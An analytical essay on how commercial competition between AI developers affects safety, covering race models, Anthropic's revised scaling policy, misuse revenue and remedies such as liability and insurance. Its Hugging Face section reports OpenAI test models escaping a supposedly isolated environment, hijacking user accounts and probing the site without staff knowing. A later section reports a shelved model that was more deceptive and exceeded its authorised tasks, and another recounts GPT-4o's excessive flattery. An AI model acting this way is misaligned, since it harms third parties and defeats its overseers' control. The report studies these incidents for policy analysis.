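The International AI Safety Report describes how a developer that delays a model for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious one. Financial commitments add to the pressure. Anthropic has promised to pay for years of compute, but its customers, as Kahn points out, can leave at any time.

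Not everyone accepts that the race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate the prize. If B would copy A's decision, A would get $10 billion by testing and $6 billion by not testing, so testing is the selfish choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much gloomier model, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The prospect of disaster deters a player only if holding back makes the disaster less likely, and holding back may not do so if a rival would cause the disaster anyway.

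### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is small, skimping on safety affects who wins more than skill does. The parameter *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

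If no team knows anyone's capability, lowering *s* slightly raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, each unit of lost safety does damage only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

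| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing about capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk of disaster here rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Shared ownership might reduce enmity between companies a little. For example, Google owns part of Anthropic, so it loses less than it otherwise would if Claude beats Gemini.

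The race is also more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing about them. If every team's capability is public, the leader gives up as much safety as it needs to stay ahead, which is a lot when the second team is close. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster.

In this model each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and decide when to stop. It opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an agreement would be hard to enforce.

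In the model, when the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does, so quick and reliable news about a rival makes stopping possible. If the news travels too slowly, both may keep racing until there is a disaster. But faster news doesn't always help, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

Secrecy about new models also makes restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If a company can hide its progress until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an informal truce more attractive.

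Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. He models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through it in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to suit the companies' joint interests, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If every company instead had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety but could go as fast as it liked, the chance would fall only to 53.6%. (Anthropic's own estimate for one week in July was 6% of its research compute.)

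These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't a forecast. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that companies race at the assumed speed. His model leaves customers out of the companies' final payoff, so it can't show whether buyers would reward a slower company.

### Does safety sell?

There is little good evidence of what buyers would pay for a safer model, so their behaviour is the best guide. Large companies review a supplier's security before approving it, which puts real pressure on developers to be safer, but these reviews mainly protect the buyer.

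Customers may even resist a measure that burdens them to protect other people, as banks did when Anthropic began storing requests to detect attacks. The banks' pressure improved the design, but they were asking for more control over their data rather than better protection against attackers.

Governments could use their buying power to reward safety. But in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon punished the developer for its limits on use. President Trump later signed an executive order that lets federal officials vet advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The results could have helped other buyers, but the White House decided to keep its vetting framework secret (Forlini, 2026). A hospital choosing between two models therefore can't see what standard either of them met.

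Insurers could also encourage safety by charging careful developers less. For catastrophic risks, this is still mostly a proposal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that governments would have to make this insurance compulsory, because developers largely put off dealing with these risks.

A reputation for safety may have helped Anthropic win business customers, but it didn't protect the company's growth in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thinks its models fell behind. OpenAI gained ground that quarter despite having just had one of the worst safety failures in the industry's history.

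### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, through a previously unknown security flaw. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff hadn't told them to do this and didn't know about it for several days. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) later revealed that OpenAI's agents had been taking over users' accounts and probing the site since May.

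Business customers had good reason to worry, because many of them give OpenAI's agents access to their files and systems. An executive at Presidio, which sells technology to companies, called the break-in "extremely scary" in Alspach (2026), *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

OpenAI's sales show no sign that many customers left. Its business revenue doubled in the third quarter, to about $5 billion. Almost all of that quarter fell either after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in or in the weeks just before the admission. ChatGPT's audience also kept growing.

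A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed in that growth. If the break-in reduced OpenAI's business sales by 5%, the company lost about $260 million in revenue, compared with a rise of $2.5 billion. OpenAI had also released new models and cut prices that summer, and some customers may have had contracts they couldn't leave immediately.

Customers who wanted a safer supplier may not have known where to go. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* mentions an incident at Anthropic soon after OpenAI's. The victim of OpenAI's incident was also a third party. If the agents had deleted the files of a thousand paying customers instead, OpenAI would probably have lost more business, even if the total damage had been smaller.

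### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

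OpenAI may have been putting safety before sales, but a purely commercial company could have made the same choice. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product for the businesses that supply half of OpenAI's revenue. Another incident so soon after the Hugging Face incident could also have hurt OpenAI's efforts to raise money and its plan to list in 2027.

The delay probably cost OpenAI little as well. The company was already selling a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If GPT-6.1 would have raised sales by 5%, a month without it cost about $210 million at OpenAI's September run-rate. A 2% chance of an accident that lowered OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation by 1% would have an expected cost of $250 million, slightly more than the month's lost sales.

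Those percentages are guesses, but they show that caution can be profitable when a fault is likely to become public. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that safety tests can stop a release, but it reveals little about why OpenAI stopped this one. A harder test would be a popular model with a flaw that customers were unlikely to notice.

### Anthropic's changed promises

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards before Anthropic trained or released a model that reached them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if that would be dangerous.

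Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation of competition, not because it had lost customers by pausing.

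Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It had managed the earlier safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost.

The new policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

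| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as long as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, while the lead lasts |
| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard that costs no more | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

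The last row is the most dangerous case, and the one where keeping a promise would require the greatest sacrifice. It corresponds to A's choice in the payoff table after B has cut testing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when no promise applies, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the changes. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. GovAI also welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

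I think the episode is fair evidence that competition erodes commitments, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's models became more dangerous as a result. Anthropic also didn't give way on everything, since in the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost that customer.

Anthropic takes a similar position on slowing down. After Amodei called in September for slower development at the frontier, Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and other leaders expressed support. But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone. Gan's model gives that position some support, because in the model rivals slow only part of the way when one company holds back. However, a company that just didn't want to lose sales would take the same position. Critics also warn that government limits could protect the companies already ahead.

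Anthropic's shareholders may have little power to demand that it move faster. Mowshowitz expects the founders to stay in control for a long time through a special class of shares. He also thinks Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety, which suggests that investors can influence what a company says even when they can't outvote its founders.

### Customers who want fewer limits

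Enforcing usage rules directly costs developers revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules supplied an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

If Anthropic had lost all of that revenue, and saved the average cost of serving those customers, it would have been $1.4 billion to $2 billion worse off. That is a third to almost half of its adjusted operating profit for the period. Anthropic therefore has a large financial incentive to be lenient, although during a chip shortage it could have offset part of the loss by selling some of the capacity to other customers.

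The estimate doesn't show how much dangerous use Anthropic tolerated, because it includes breaches of commercial terms, such as copying Claude. A customer may also have broken a rule once and spent the rest of its money on ordinary work.

Customers sometimes want a riskier product without breaking any rules. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said the new model was less inclined to flatter people. Excessive flattery had forced it to withdraw a GPT-4o update that April. Many users were angry, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth or had come to treat it as a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

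Those users weren't necessarily asking for flattery, and OpenAI had given them no time to adjust. But the campaign shows how quickly a developer may respond to paying customers, even when they want a model that it considers worse for some of them. It also shows that a small group can be enough to get that response. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

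### Does success buy influence over the rules?

Developers that worry about AI risk counter that a successful company can study the most capable models, set an example that its rivals copy, and get a hearing from governments. On this view, some compromises may be worth making to stay in the lead. Anthropic calls its hope that rivals will copy good practice a "race to the top".

Its best example is the scaling policy. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Some developers also adopted filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

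The timing supports the claim that rivals copied Anthropic, but it doesn't show that sales gave Anthropic its influence. At the time, Anthropic's revenue was less than a tenth of OpenAI's. Governments were also asking for safety policies. Britain, for example, asked the leading developers to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

A newer example dates from October 2026, when Anthropic was much larger. Anthropic announced that six staff from the evaluation group METR would have access similar to an employee's. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. OpenAI may have begun talks with them before Anthropic's announcement, so this example too is only suggestive.

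Commercial success hasn't yet brought Anthropic the limit on speed that Amodei wants. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They made voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race.

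Rivals seem to copy practices that cost little or that governments already want. A long pause would cost far more, and no leading developer has yet offered to pause first.

### What would make safety pay?

A remedy works in the payoff table if it makes testing the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. The table below shows A's earnings under several remedies, in billions of dollars. The amounts are invented, and each remedy applies equally to B.

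| Remedy | If B tests: A tests / A cuts | If B cuts: A tests / A cuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 11 | 5 / 6 |
| Published ratings reduce the business won by cutting tests to $1 billion | 10 / 9 | 7 / 6 |
| A developer must pay for 30% of the harm its model does to outsiders | 10 / 8 | 5 / 3 |
| Insurance costs $1.5 billion more for an untested model | 10 / 9.5 | 5 / 4.5 |
| A $4 billion fine, with a 50% chance of being caught | 10 / 9 | 5 / 4 |

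Outside evaluators can find things that customers can't, but their findings don't change these numbers unless somebody acts on them. Their independence also matters. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

Evaluators could also help rivals trust one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company is more willing to hold back if it can quickly confirm that its competitor is doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should be careful about what they publish, because a leader that learns its rival is close may cut more corners. News that a rival has kept its safeguards or stopped training would be less likely to cause this than a detailed account of the rival's progress.

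Safety ratings would let buyers compare models without running their own tests. They would help most with faults that hurt the buyer. Even with reliable ratings, a company may not pay extra to protect strangers unless its own customers or staff insist. Developers could also train models to do well on the rating tests without making them safer in general.

Liability makes developers pay for harm to people who are not their customers. In the payoff table, a developer changes its decision if it must pay for more than 10% of the outside harm. California is trying to apply this kind of pressure. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, it sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable.

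The threat of liability is weaker for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but a developer worth $1.5 trillion faces an expected loss of at most $1.5 billion. The developer may also doubt that courts would still function after the worst catastrophes.

Insurance makes developers pay some of the cost of an accident before it happens. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* proposes that insurers enforce minimum precautions as a condition of compulsory cover. A developer that cut testing would then face a higher premium this year instead of a small chance of ruin later. But insurers have almost no past AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and they couldn't pay out trillions of dollars, so governments would probably have to cover the largest losses.

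A law can bind all the developers in a country at once, so that none loses business to a domestic rival by testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, includes independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Audits make violations easier to find, so a smaller fine would be enough to deter them. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the fine in the payoff table would have to exceed $10 billion.

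Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise spending on safety, but that strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Some people would consider slower adoption of frontier AI a benefit. A national law also leaves foreign developers free to cut their tests, so domestic developers would have the same complaint about foreign rivals that they now have about one another.
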